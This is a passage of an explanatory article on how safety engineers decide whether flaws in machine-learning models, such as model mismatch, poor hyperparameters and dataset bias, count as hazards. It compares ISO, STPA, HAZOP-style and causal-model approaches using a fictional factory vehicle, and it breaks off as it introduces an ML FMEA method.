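# When model mismatch, hyperparameter choice and dataset bias count as safety hazards

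## What is a hazard, and what does safety-critical mean?

A machine-learning component is software whose behaviour comes largely from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Manufacturers build such components into cars, medical devices and factory machines, where a wrong output can lead to an injury. Developers may pick an unsuitable type of model, choose a training setting badly, or collect data that do not resemble the conditions in which the machine will work. Any of these flaws can make a product worse, but not all of them can hurt somebody. Safety engineering, a field much older than machine learning, has terms for distinguishing the flaws that can cause harm from those that only make a product worse.

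### A vehicle on a factory floor

For example, a driverless vehicle might carry parts across a factory floor where people also walk. A camera films the way ahead, and a neural network (a type of machine-learning model) detects people in the images. When the network's output marks a person in the path, the controller slows or stops the vehicle. A separate laser scanner, which has no learned component, measures the distance to whatever is in front and can stop the vehicle regardless of the network's output.

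The camera is useful even with a scanner on the vehicle, because a scanner gives much the same reading for a worker and for a crate. A vehicle with only a scanner would stop for both, and stopping reduces production. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS. They write that light barriers, cages and low speeds protect workers but keep machines well below their technical limits.

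The vehicle is a fictional example, similar to the one in *Challenges of Machine Learning Applied to Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pereira and Thomas, 2020). That paper lists the hazards that each stage of developing a machine-learning system could introduce, and illustrates them with an autonomous transport vehicle on a shop floor.

### Harm, hazard and risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft standards, defines most of the basic terms. *Harm* is injury to people, or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. This definition is broad, and Britain's product-safety office, OPSS, applies the same one to products, substances, processes and premises. Engineers disagree about whether "hazard" should also cover a flaw in a dataset or only dangerous states of the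 whole system, but the broad definition is enough to start with.

A heavy moving vehicle is a hazard even in an empty hall. When a worker steps into its path, the worker is exposed to the hazard, and this is called a *hazardous situation*. If the vehicle then fails to brake and breaks the worker's ankle, the failure to brake is a *hazardous event* and the broken ankle is the harm.

*Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. In the ISO/IEC scheme the probability depends on how much people are exposed, on whether the hazardous event occurs, and on whether anybody can still avoid or limit the harm. For the vehicle this means how often workers cross the route, how often the vehicle fails to brake for one of them, and whether the worker has room to step aside. Analysts who need a ranking commonly just multiply:

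$$\text{risk} = \text{probability of harm} \times \text{severity of harm}$$

According to *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned parts, exact numbers for likelihood and severity are usually unnecessary, and rough categories such as "unlikely" and "severe" are enough to show what is urgent. ISO/IEC ask only for a "combination" of the two. This is more cautious than asking for their product, which can give a rare death and a frequent bruise the same score.

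ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not *tolerable*, so a safe system can still carry some risk. They define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context under the current values of society. This level can differ for the same machine in different contexts. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, gives the example of an aircraft that has one tolerable risk in commercial service and another in military service.

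A *risk control* is a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. ISO/IEC rank these measures by priority. Design changes come first, such as lowering the vehicle's top speed or routing it away from the walkway. Guards and protective devices, such as the laser scanner, come next, and information for users comes last. Design changes rank highest because they stay in effect, whereas guards can fail or people can bypass them, and people do not always follow instructions. In its standard for medical devices, ISO (2019) also expects manufacturers to keep monitoring whether their controls are effective after installing them.

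The National Academies define a system as *safety-critical* when its failure or malfunction can harm users, the public or the environment, or cause some other catastrophe. Their usual examples are nuclear reactors, cars and aircraft. Standards grade such systems by how much depends on them, so being safety-critical is partly a matter of degree.

Engineers also apply the term *safety-critical* to single components and flaws, which requires more care. When they call a flaw *non-safety-critical*, they judge that it cannot contribute to unacceptable harm in a stated operating context, which covers the place, the people, their tasks, the speeds and the surrounding equipment. The exact test differs between standards, but under all of them the judgement means very little without the stated context.

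### Why software alone is neither safe nor unsafe

Software cannot injure anyone by itself. In a column for Communications of the ACM, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson lists the belief that it can as the first of several common misconceptions about software and safety. She explains that software does not catch fire or explode, and that physical harm usually takes physical energy. The chapter *Safety* extends the point to learned models. A model's output leads to harm through a machine that acts on it, such as a controller that accelerates a vehicle, or through a person who acts on it, such as a physician who follows a program's suggestion of an unsafe radiation treatment. The chapter also counts stress and financial loss as harms, while Leveson considers only physical damage. This difference hardly matters on the factory floor, because the energy that could injure someone there is in the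 moving vehicle.

A more reliable component therefore does not automatically make a system safer. *Reliability* is the degree to which a component meets its specification, and the chapter uses an example from Leveson to distinguish it from safety. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, it may do so at a higher pressure and explode more violently. A valve that releases gas in time can make the tank safer even with thinner walls. Similarly, a better network reduces the number of people that the vehicle's camera system misses, while the laser scanner limits the consequences of a miss.

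Accidents can also happen when every component works as specified. The parts may interact in a way nobody foresaw, a designer may have assumed something false about the surroundings, or the owner may run the system outside the conditions it was built for.

The project of Kurzidem and colleagues shows that whether a model's error is dangerous depends on where the model is used in a system. Their network detects people near a fixed robot arm, and a detection triggers a safety stop of the arm. Driverless vehicles share the hall, but the white paper assumes that they have a separate stop function without AI and leaves the matter outside its scope. So if the network misses a worker, the miss can be dangerous at the arm and, on that assumption, irrelevant to the vehicles a few metres away.

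### How a supervised model learns

The network in the vehicle is a product of *supervised learning*. Developers collect *training data*, in this case images of factory floors, and attach to each image a *label*, the correct answer: where the people are, if there are any. The *model* is a mathematical function that turns an image into an output. Its *parameters* are the numbers inside it that determine what it computes, and a large network has millions or billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers step by step so as to reduce a *loss*, which measures how far the outputs lie from the labels. With $f$ for the model, $\theta$ for its parameters, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the $i$-th of $n$ images and its label, training looks for

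$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

The search rarely brings the loss to zero, and the National Academies point out that even zero loss would not guarantee a correct output on a new image.

A *hyperparameter* is a setting that the developer chooses and that training does not learn from the data. Examples are the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, and the network's depth, which is its number of layers. The *decision threshold* is a similar setting. A detector typically gives each candidate a score, and somebody must choose the minimum score at which the vehicle treats the candidate as a person.

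Developers keep back some labelled data as a *test set* to measure how well the model does on images it has not learned from. A *false positive* is an object, such as a crate, that the model marks as a person, which makes the vehicle stop unnecessarily. A *false negative* is a person whom the model fails to detect. A higher threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Kurzidem and colleagues concentrated on false negatives because those can lead to a collision with the arm. Their test set held 7,532 labelled persons in 2,520 frames, and the model missed 1,897 of them, about a quarter. They deliberately included hard cases, among them people entirely hidden from view, so this figure does not estimate the miss rate on an ordinary working day.

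Still, error rates in machine learning are far higher than those safety engineers are used to. The National Academies compare a 5 percent error rate, an excellent result on the image benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below $10^{-9}$ that engineers expect of critical subsystems. One figure measures misclassified pictures and the other failed equipment, but the gap is wide enough that the comparison is still meaningful. The committee concludes that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close this gap.

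A test result also tells developers little if the test images look unlike the ones the vehicle will meet. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the inputs in operation:

$$p_{\text{training}}(x) \neq p_{\text{operation}}(x)$$

The factory might replace its lamps or issue overalls in a new colour, and the model could then receive inputs that its training data doesn't cover. In the National Academies' view, nobody should trust a learned model on such inputs. Existing methods also have difficulty identifying them.

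### Three meanings of bias

Pereira and Thomas list "bias" as a hazard both in handling data and in developing the model, with a different meaning each time. The word has a third meaning in public debate about AI.

*Dataset bias* is a systematic difference between the data developers collected and the conditions the system will meet. Kurzidem and colleagues note that most person-detection datasets show people standing or walking. A detector trained on them may miss a worker who bends down to tie a shoe. Such bias can cause a distribution shift from the first day of operation. New lamps also cause a distribution shift, perhaps years after developers carefully collected the data.

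"Systematic" is the important word in that definition, and a calculation in the white paper shows why. The project's limit was $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour. A miss rate of 0.2518 per person is hopeless against such a limit, so Kurzidem and colleagues considered combining several frames. If misses in successive frames were independent, the probability of nine in a row would be

$$0.2518^{9} \approx 4 \times 10^{-6}$$

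which is below the limit. They attach the condition themselves: the frames must be statistically independent, with no systematic errors. The crouching worker breaks it. A network that misses him in one frame because it has hardly ever seen such a pose will probably miss him in the next eight as well. (The comparison has a further weakness, since it sets a probability per run of nine frames against a limit per hour, and an hour contains a great many such runs.)

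*Statistical bias* is a property of an estimator, that is, of a rule for calculating an unknown quantity from data. If $\hat{d}$ is the estimate and $d$ the true value, the bias is the average error over many repeated samples:

$$\text{Bias}(\hat{d}) = \mathbb{E}[\hat{d}] - d$$

A bias in the strict sense need not be a defect. If the vehicle's software estimated the distance to each person as slightly too short on average, the estimator would be biased, and the vehicle would brake a little early. Pereira and Thomas's "algorithm bias" seems to be a bias of this kind, though they describe it only briefly, as a mathematical property of an algorithm that is introduced by the choice of model.

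The third meaning is *unfair treatment*, in which a system puts members of some group at a disadvantage without good reason, as when lending software rejects creditworthy applicants from one group more often than from another. More than one meaning can apply to the same case. If the vehicle's network missed wheelchair users more often than people on foot because the training images contained hardly any wheelchair users, the dataset would be biased, the treatment would be unfair, and someone could be injured. But a biased dataset doesn't always lead to unfair treatment. A dataset with no dusty images is biased for use in a dusty hall, yet the resulting misses may affect everyone equally.

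### A list of flaws and limited time

Pereira and Thomas list 22 entries across five stages of development, from incomplete requirements to a changed operating environment. A more concrete list for one particular vehicle might include a network architecture that handles small, distant figures poorly, an untuned learning rate, and training images taken only during the day shift. Any of these could add false negatives, and each takes time to investigate and money to fix. The factory will not pay to fix everything, so the analyst has to decide which flaws can hurt someone on this floor, with these workers and this laser scanner, and which can wait.

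## Is a flaw in a model or dataset itself a hazard?

Pereira and Thomas call every entry on their list a hazard, including biased data and an unsuitable model. Other safety engineers would say that a dataset with images from only the day shift is a reason why a vehicle might later hit somebody, but not itself a hazard. This disagreement is partly about words, but safety teams commonly keep a log in which each hazard gets an analysis and a responsible person, so a flaw that does not count as a hazard may get neither.

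### Competing definitions

*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) gives the broadest definition of an *AI hazard*, as an underlying cause of an AI system's inability to do what its application requires. Its list of 24 hazards includes insufficient data representation, poor model design choices, and over- and underfitting (a model that follows its training data too closely or too loosely). Hyperparameters are not listed separately, though a badly chosen network depth would presumably count as a poor design choice. The paper adds that AI hazards are in essence potential sources of harm, which brings them under the ISO/IEC definition, because that definition doesn't specify how directly a source must produce the harm. The day-shift images are a source of harm only in this loose sense, since they contribute to it indirectly.

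In Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the word has a much narrower meaning. She and her co-author John Thomas define a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with some worst-case conditions in the environment. On the factory floor, one such state is a moving vehicle with a person closer than its stopping distance, and the worst case is that the person does not step aside. Biased data enter the analysis later, as a *causal factor* that helps explain how the vehicle got into that state, because a dataset is not itself a state of the vehicle.

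Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three systems with learned components. In STPA, the analyst decides which losses matter and which hazards could lead to them, then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system. The analyst then looks for *unsafe control actions*, which are actions or omissions by a controller that could lead to a hazard, and for the circumstances that could cause them. In one of the three systems, a Dutch project to predict sepsis in preterm infants, the data team takes an unsafe control action if it picks the wrong clinical variables as inputs.

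Whether a flawed model counts as a hazard in STPA also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. Rismani and colleagues give the example of builders repairing a roof, who can put up fences on that roof but not on the neighbour's, so they count only the hazards of their own roof. In the sepsis project they drew one boundary around the development of the model. One hazard within it was that the system "creates a model or output that does not meet performance requirements", which is very close to calling a bad model a hazard. Similarly, a poor network is a cause of a hazard if the analyst draws the boundary around the factory vehicle, but it can be the hazard itself, caused by the choice of images, if the boundary is around the developers' office.

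Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) offer a compromise in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They divide a system into three levels, which are the whole machine, the development of its learned component, and the inside of that component. They count only problems of the whole machine as full hazards. Deviations on the other two levels are *latent hazards*, because they involve no hardware and so cannot lead directly to an accident. Qi and colleagues tried this on an underwater robot that uses a camera to find its dock, and examined data collection and hyperparameter setting separately.

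The compromise still leaves it partly unclear whether a data flaw is a latent hazard or a cause of one. By their definition, any deviation during data collection is a latent hazard, but in their worked example the latent hazard is "low prediction accuracy", and labelling mistakes and missing data are causes of it. The term is useful nonetheless, because it keeps a development flaw in the safety analysis without equating it with a robot that is about to hit something.

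### Where medical guidance places bias

ISO 14971, the 2019 risk management standard that medical device manufacturers use, places the hazard earlier than STPA does. *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024) describes the standard's model of risk as a chain in which a hazard leads through a sequence of events to a hazardous situation, which then results in harm. In STPA, the hazard comes just before the loss, roughly where ISO 14971 has the hazardous situation. Two analysts can therefore agree on everything that might happen and still apply "hazard" to different points in the same sequence.

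Under ISO 14971, then, bias could be a hazard or one of the events that follow from a hazard. The main guide to applying the standard to machine learning is *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), by the British standards body BSI and the American medical instruments association AAMI. It gives examples of hazards related to machine learning in one table and examples of events and circumstances in another. Its scope statement, though, lists bias with data management and algorithm training as an area where machine learning increases risks or creates new ones, rather than as a hazard or an event.

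The guide's introduction describes how a system learns incorrectly, makes wrong inferences as a result, and then recommends or starts actions that can lead to harm. One of its examples, a clear case of dataset bias, is an image classifier that had to tell wolves from huskies and learned to look for snow, because the wolf photographs often had snow in the background.

ISO published its own guidance, technical specification 24971-2, in June 2026. The final draft (ISO, 2026) defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups compared with others, where "treatment" includes representation, perception, prediction and decision. By this definition, the factory's training images are biased if they represent crouching workers worse than standing ones, and the network is biased if it then misses crouching workers more often. Bias can therefore be both a cause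 and an effect in the same chain of events. Jos van Vroonhoven of Philips, who convened the working group, described it as an effect when he told Enzyme, a software vendor, that badly selected data can lead to bias.

The draft explains bias in one annex and gives examples of hazards and hazardous situations in another. Neither guide changes the ISO 14971 process, and this matters more than whether bias is called a hazard. A manufacturer must still list combinations of hazard, events, hazardous situation and harm. One that lists "biased training data" as the hazard must also list the other three, and if there is no credible harm to list, the bias has no way to cause harm.

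### Burton's causal model

Burton (2022) explains in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that established functional safety standards deal with malfunctions, such as failed hardware or programming errors. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) criticises this definition as too narrow, because a driver who trusts an assistance system too much can come to harm even though nothing has malfunctioned.

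Learned components raise a related difficulty. A network that has seen few crouching workers may run exactly as its developers built it and still miss one. Burton therefore starts from a newer car standard, ISO 21448, which also covers functions that work as designed but not well enough. His model has five steps, here with the factory vehicle as the example:

1. Development introduces a *cause*, such as unsuitable training data, or an architecture or hyperparameters with which the model cannot represent the task. The factory's team photographs only the day shift.
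2. The cause leaves an *insufficiency* in the trained model. The network is poor at finding people in dim light.
3. A *triggering condition* in the input exposes the insufficiency. A worker in dark overalls crosses an unlit aisle at night.
4. The model produces an *erroneous output*. It reports no person.
5. Post-processing, the software that checks the model's output, fails to compensate for the error, and the machine-learning system takes an *unsafe action*. It reports to the controller that the path is clear.

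The rest happens outside the learned component. The controller keeps the vehicle moving until the worker is within its stopping distance, and this situation is the hazard in STPA's sense. If the laser scanner does not stop the vehicle and the worker does not jump aside, the vehicle hits him.

Each step depends on more than the one before it. If the factory closes at six, no worker crosses the aisle at night and the insufficiency stays hidden. A check across successive frames might detect that a person has vanished from the middle of the aisle, and Burton lists comparison with a second sensor among his measures. He warns, however, that misses are often harder to catch afterwards than false alarms, and that some kinds of miss may have no effective check during operation.

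He also states what it means for the component to be safe. Let $I$ be the set of possible inputs and $M_S(i)$ the output of the whole machine-learning system, including post-processing, for the input $i$. $A(i)$ means that the input satisfies the assumptions about the surroundings, and $G$ is a guarantee that the output must fulfil, such as a limit on how many times in a row the system may miss a person. Safety then requires

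$$\forall i \in I:\quad A(i) \Rightarrow G\big(i, M_S(i)\big)$$

Nobody can prove this for every possible image. Burton therefore replaces it with a condition on probabilities, in which $P(i)$ is the probability of the input within the *operational design domain*, the documented conditions under which a system is designed to operate:

$$\frac{\sum_{i\,:\,A(i)\,\wedge\,G(i,\,M_S(i))} P(i)}{\sum_{i\,:\,A(i)} P(i)} \;\geq\; AC$$

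The acceptance criterion $AC$ is the smallest tolerable probability that the guarantee holds. How much a dataset flaw matters therefore varies. The shortage of crouching workers in the training images lowers the probability that the guarantee holds only to the extent that workers actually crouch in front of the vehicle and the system then breaks its guarantee.

Burton's model has two weaknesses. First, Burton concedes that nobody can know $P$ exactly for complex surroundings, so any calculated failure rate is an approximation. Second, both sums exclude inputs that violate the assumptions. If the team assumes that the hall is always lit, failures in the dark aisle do not count against the network, however often workers cross it. Burton asks for a separate argument that the assumptions hold in operation, but does not develop one. His paper applies the model to pedestrian detection as an example,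 without measurements, and he calls for empirical work on how causes lead to failures.

### When an accurate output is unsafe

Burton's chain includes an error by the model. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, point out that a learned component can also contribute to an accident without making an error. Like STPA, they treat a hazard as a state of the wider system. A *hazard contribution mode* is a way the component's output can move the system into such a state.

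Their analysis uses three separate limits on the error of a single output, meaning its distance from a reference such as the true value. The first determines whether the output is accurate. The second comes from the requirements, and an output that exceeds it has failed. The third is the safety threshold, which comes from the system around the component and can be smaller or larger than either of the others.

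Some invented numbers for the vehicle make this concrete. Suppose that the network also estimates the distance to a person who is standing still, and that the controller brakes when the estimate falls to 2.0 metres. The developers call an estimate accurate if it is within 0.2 metres of the truth, and the requirements allow an error of 0.5 metres. On a dry floor the vehicle needs 1.6 metres to stop, so it can tolerate an estimate that is up to 0.4 metres too long. On an oily floor it needs 1.9 metres, and the margin shrinks to 0.1. Leaving the laser scanner aside, the possible results are:

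| Estimate too long by | Floor | Accurate? | Meets the requirement? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | oily | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.15 m | oily | yes | yes | no |
| 0.30 m | dry | no | yes | yes |
| 0.45 m | dry | no | yes | no |
| 0.60 m | dry | no | no | no |

An estimate that is 0.6 metres too short fails the requirement but can still be safe, because the vehicle brakes early. On the oily floor, by contrast, the network meets its specification and the vehicle still hits someone. The specification is defective in that case, because whoever wrote the limits did not derive them from the braking distance on the worst floor.

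Smith and colleagues distinguish four modes of performance by combining accuracy with whether the performance was expected. Performance is *expected* if it matches the requirements and what developers saw during validation. It is *unexpected* if nobody anticipated it and it did not appear during validation.

A machine-learning component can contribute to a hazard even when its output is expected and accurate. Suppose a car's lane-keeping system locates lane markings and estimates the distance to them, but its developers did not consider temporary or removed markings in the training data. At a roadworks site, the network finds the remains of an old line and measures the distance to it correctly, so the car may drift into the neighbouring lane. Smith and colleagues trace this type of hazard to conditions that the safety analysis had identified as dangerous but the developers left out of both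 the data and the training objective.

In the **expected with error** mode, the same car drives on a normal road. Small errors from the sensors, their placement and the processing of the scene add up, and the network places the lane boundary farther away than it is. A steering correction meant to keep the car in its lane then causes it to leave the lane. Unbalanced training data and a training objective that takes too little account of the safety threshold can both contribute to this mode.

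**Unexpected and accurate.** An unmanned aircraft has learned to avoid collisions by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a high score, called the reward. In many situations, banking left earns a high reward. A piloted aircraft suddenly appears head-on at short range. The rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right. The pilot banks right but the unmanned aircraft banks left, so both turn towards the same side.

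**Unexpected with error.** A pedestrian in dark clothes stands against an equally dark background in poor visibility. The detector did well on average in validation but misses this person, and the car does not brake. The worker in the unlit aisle is a similar case if nobody had thought of the night shift.

Whether a case belongs to an accurate mode depends on the reference that the analyst chooses. The lane-keeping network is accurate about where paint is, and the aircraft's action is optimal under the reward that its developers wrote. Both outputs would count as errors if the references were the lane currently in force and a reward that included the rules of the air. In practice, the reference in the accurate modes leaves out something that matters for safety, and reducing the measured error will not fix that.

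Smith and colleagues acknowledge that expected and unexpected modes differ little in their effect on the system. The distinction matters mainly for the remedy. Developers can largely prevent the expected modes, for example with better data. They depend more on protection during operation, such as monitors and fail-safe mechanisms, to deal with the unexpected ones. Smith and colleagues support the scheme only with examples, and they describe it as a guide to thinking, not a complete list.

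### What the definition changes in practice

A broad definition of a hazard produces a long list. Schnitzer and colleagues shorten it by selecting the hazards that can occur at the current stage of development, then asking domain experts and data scientists which of those matter for the application. They illustrate the procedure with a neural network that detects a type of power-grid ground fault that can start wildfires. In this small trial, they simulated the process by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert for four hours in total, and they present four of the 24 hazards.

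One of the four was "discriminative data bias", which Schnitzer and colleagues set aside because the data contained only voltages and currents. That is reasonable, since the entry covers discrimination against groups of people, but it doesn't establish that the measurements represent the grids where the network will work. They have a separate entry for unrepresentative data, and in the same case study they keep "data drift" as relevant because grids differ in location and climate. But an engineer who later finds "data bias" marked "not relevant" in the log could easily conclude that the data had been found representative too.

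The long list is useful because each flaw gets someone to deal with it. Schnitzer and colleagues assign every entry to a stage of development and to a level that indicates who should act. For a poor choice of model, they suggest that the developer record the reasons for the choice and a second person review them.

A narrow definition gives a shorter list of hazards, but analysts can then overlook flaws in development. When Qi and colleagues analyzed their underwater robot as a whole machine, they could identify "misclassification" as a cause of crashes, but not remedies that concern how developers train the network. Rismani and colleagues found a similar gap between teams. Model developers often use datasets that another group collected at another time, with no channel for reporting problems back.

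STPA can handle this if the analyst includes development within the system boundary. Rismani and colleagues say a strength of their approach is that it connects each harm to the people who can prevent it. But it takes a lot of work. They drew nine control diagrams for three systems, and the information for one system, an insulin pump, came from monthly meetings over eight months. They were also developing a method, so a company might need less time, but probably more than a four-hour interview.

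Whether the phrase "non-safety-critical hazard" makes sense also depends on the definition. In the broad vocabulary it does, because a biased dataset can be listed as a hazard and then turn out to have no way of causing injury in a particular factory. In STPA it is nearly a contradiction, because a state that cannot lead to a loss is not a hazard. An STPA analyst would instead say that the bias is not a causal factor for any hazard of this vehicle. Both analysts need the same evidence that something interrupts the chain of events from the images to an injured worker and will continue to do so.

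## How do analysts find such flaws before deployment?

Tests catch some flaws, but a test set often has the same gaps as the training data. If a factory's training and test images all come from the day shift, a network that misses people in dim light can pass. Analysts therefore also go through a description of the system, or of how developers build it, and ask at each point what could go wrong.

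The published methods fall into roughly four kinds:

| Method | What analysts work through | What they ask | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle review | The stages of development | Which known flaws could arise here? | A list of relevant flaws |
| Guide-word study | A diagram of the system's parts | What if there is none of this, or less, or the wrong kind? | Deviations with causes, consequences and remedies |
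| Failure mode and effects analysis | The steps of a process | How can this step fail, and with what effect? | A table of failures in order of priority |
| Control-based analysis | A diagram of who or what controls what | When would this decision be unsafe? | Unsafe decisions and the circumstances behind them |

### A checklist for every stage

In *Challenges of Machine Learning Applied to Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pereira and Thomas follow a machine-learning component from its requirements to its deployment and ask what each stage could introduce. These are their 22 entries:

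| Stage | Entries |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Incomplete definition of data; incorrect objective function; inadequate performance measure; incomplete testing and verification; inadequate safe operating values |
| Data management | Inadequate distribution; insufficient dataset size; bias; irrelevance; quality deficiencies |
| Model development | Model mismatch; bias; (hyper)parameter mismatch; performance measure mismatch; error rate; lack of interpretability |
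| Testing and verification | Incompleteness; non-representative distribution |
| Deployment | Differences in computation platforms; operational environment; non-detection of potentially incorrect outputs; new data and continuous learning |

*Model mismatch* means that the chosen model or architecture does not fit the application and so does not fully cover the requirements. Pereira and Thomas say the right choice depends on the amount of training data, the number of relevant features, the need for interpretability, and the time and computing power available. Limited computing power often leads developers to choose simpler models that perform worse. The factory's team might face this choice if the vehicle's on-board computer is too slow for the network that best detects distant people.

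The entry on hyperparameters is much shorter. It covers how developers choose hyperparameters and set a model's initial parameters, because both can change the results of the same training process. An analyst using this checklist would know to ask whether the team had tuned the learning rate, but wouldn't learn from it how a bad learning rate affects a vehicle.

Pereira and Thomas divide bias in data into four types. *Sample bias* arises when examples are missing, as with the crouching workers. *Measurement bias* can arise when all samples come from one source, such as a single camera. *Confirmation bias*, in their usage, covers features that appear together in the data by coincidence. If every worker in the images wore an orange vest, the network might learn to detect vests. *Exclusion bias* arises when developers remove important samples or features while preparing the data. The separate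 "bias" entry under model development is the algorithm bias mentioned earlier.

Reviewing each stage of development is useful mainly because an omission in one stage can lead to flaws in later stages that go by different names. If the requirements omit the night shift, the data definition is incomplete. The training images then have an inadequate distribution, and the test images probably do too, so an analyst who starts with the test results may see nothing wrong. If an analyst catches the omission in the requirements, the factory doesn't have to take a second round of photographs.

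The entries are of quite different kinds, though. "Error rate" is a property of every learned model, and Pereira and Thomas say that a model nobody can interpret may not be a hazard. Most entries explain how a flaw could make the model worse. To work out how a worse model could injure a worker, an analyst also needs to know about the laser scanner, the speed of the vehicle and the people in the hall, details that a general checklist cannot contain.

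Schnitzer and colleagues try to make a checklist easier to act on by classifying their 24 entries along three axes. Two of them are the stage of development and the level, both mentioned earlier. The level separates flaws in the AI software from flaws in the whole application, including the hardware and surroundings, where experts on the application have to help the developers. The third axis, the *mode*, indicates which methods are suitable:

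- Developers can measure *technical* flaws and sometimes correct them automatically. Insufficient data representation is one of these.
- *Socio-technical* flaws, such as data that discriminate against a group, also require human judgement about what to measure.
- *Procedural* flaws come from people's decisions, which are hard to quantify. Poor model design choices belong here, which is why the main check is the written justification mentioned earlier.

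This classification probably gives too little weight to measurement in choosing a model. Although a bad choice may stem from a flawed procedure, developers can still measure its effects. A written justification can show that a developer considered the alternatives, but the factory's team could also train two architectures on the same images and count how many distant people each one misses.

For each relevant flaw, the team sets an acceptance criterion, checks whether the system meets it and applies a remedy if not. Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate this with the power-grid network described earlier, whose measurements can be noisy. The team would compare the network's performance on normal data and on artificially disturbed data, and set a limit on how much it may drop. If the drop exceeded that limit, developers could retrain the network with disturbed examples. They would then have to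 check its overall performance again, because training for robustness can reduce accuracy. If no remedy is sufficient, the team has to tell the developer and add other safeguards.

The power-grid case shows that a team can follow the procedure, but not that the procedure finds the important flaws, so Schnitzer and colleagues go too far in concluding that it showed the framework's effectiveness. They describe what the team would do if it found an intolerable drop, but report no measurements from before or after a remedy. They also compiled the list around this project's requirements, so it is not surprising that the list suited the project.

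### Guide words

A checklist only helps find flaws that somebody has already listed. Chemical engineers have used a more open-ended method, the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), for about fifty years. A team of experts divides a plant into parts called *nodes*, such as a pipe or a pump. For each node they combine an *attribute*, such as flow, with a *guide word*, such as "no", "more" or "less". Each combination describes a possible *deviation* from what the designers intended. The team then discusses what could cause the deviation (a blocked valve might cause "no flow"), what would happen and how to prevent it.

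HILLS, the three-level version by Qi and colleagues, applies this to learned components. The guide word "less", which could mean too little water in a chemical plant, means a smaller amount of data in HILLS. Qi and colleagues also add guide words, including "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed", which describes data that an attacker has altered. They name eleven nodes for their underwater robot. Some are ordinary parts of the machine, such as its hardware and data transmission. Others are development activities, such as data collection, labelling and hyperparameter setting, or functions inside the network, such as extracting features from an image.

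HILLS is unusually specific about hyperparameters. At the development level, it lists "wrong setting" as a cause of an inappropriate hyperparameter and suggests a sanity check as one remedy. Qi and colleagues also list particular mistakes inside the network. Too few layers make feature extraction imprecise, and too large a learning rate can leave parts of the network permanently inactive. The remedies suggested for these mistakes are less useful. For example, "Choosing suitable learning rate" does not help a developer recognize that the current rate is unsuitable.

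The published list of nodes has no entry for choosing the model. An analyst might still find a poor architecture through the entry on too few layers, but a team that picked the wrong type of model could complete the study without questioning that choice.

The levels are supposed to let analysts trace a flaw in development up to a dangerous movement of the machine. Qi and colleagues do not print a full chain that starts with "less data", but it is possible to assemble one from their tables with some added links:

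| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The team collects too few images of the dock in murky water | "Less" data at the data-collection node; the murky water is invented |
| The network's predictions are inaccurate | Published: missing or incomplete data can cause low prediction accuracy |
| The network fails to find the dock, so the robot has no location for it | Inferred: the published rows for "no localisation" give only hardware causes |
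| The path planner has no target and the robot takes no action | Partly published: planning uses the location, and the two "no" deviations may be related |
| The current pushes the robot into an unsafe area, an "erratic trajectory" | Published |

The inferred links are plausible, but a team would need evidence for them from this particular robot. It may circle and look again when it cannot see the dock, which would end the chain before the robot drifts.

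Qi and colleagues suggest finding links between levels by looking for shared or related guide words, such as "no localisation" and "no action", but similar wording can badly mislead an analyst. In the published tables, a common cause of an erratic trajectory is "no data from sensor", meaning that the camera sends nothing while the robot is under water. Having too few training images is also a lack of data, but that problem arose months earlier, in an office. An analyst who linked the two because of the wording might choose the camera monitor that Qi and colleagues list as a remedy for blank images. That monitor would not react to a sharp image of a dock that the network had never learned to recognise. Their acoustic guidance system could help in both cases because it provides a second way of locating the dock, much the same role as the laser scanner has on the factory vehicle.

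They acknowledge that matching guide words works only when the experts have used identical ones. As an alternative, they sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. These probabilities are illustrative, and experts would have to supply real ones.

HAZOP also has a limitation that more guide words cannot remove, because its users assume that problems come from deviations from the designers' intent. The lane-keeping system described earlier, which accurately followed an old road marking, did what its designers intended. A study of deviations could easily miss this hazard unless the team also questioned the intent.

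The advice on when to stop carries a further risk. Qi and colleagues assume that remedies for the whole machine are easier than remedies inside the network, so a team can skip the innermost level if it has already found and dealt with all hazards higher up. This saves a lot of work, but if the factory's team relied on the laser scanner and stopped there, it would have no record of how the network fails when somebody later moves or removes the scanner.

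Qi and colleagues demonstrate all this on one research robot. They do not compare their findings with the robot's actual failures or with another team's analysis, so it is unclear how much a HILLS study would miss.

### Failure modes of the development process

A *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) works from the bottom up. Analysts take one part or step at a time, list the ways it can fail and work out how each failure affects the next level up. Car manufacturers apply a version called process FMEA to production-line steps such as tightening a bolt. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, applies process FMEA to the steps of producing a machine-learning model. Five of the six authors work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and the sixth works at the testing company TÜV Rheinland.

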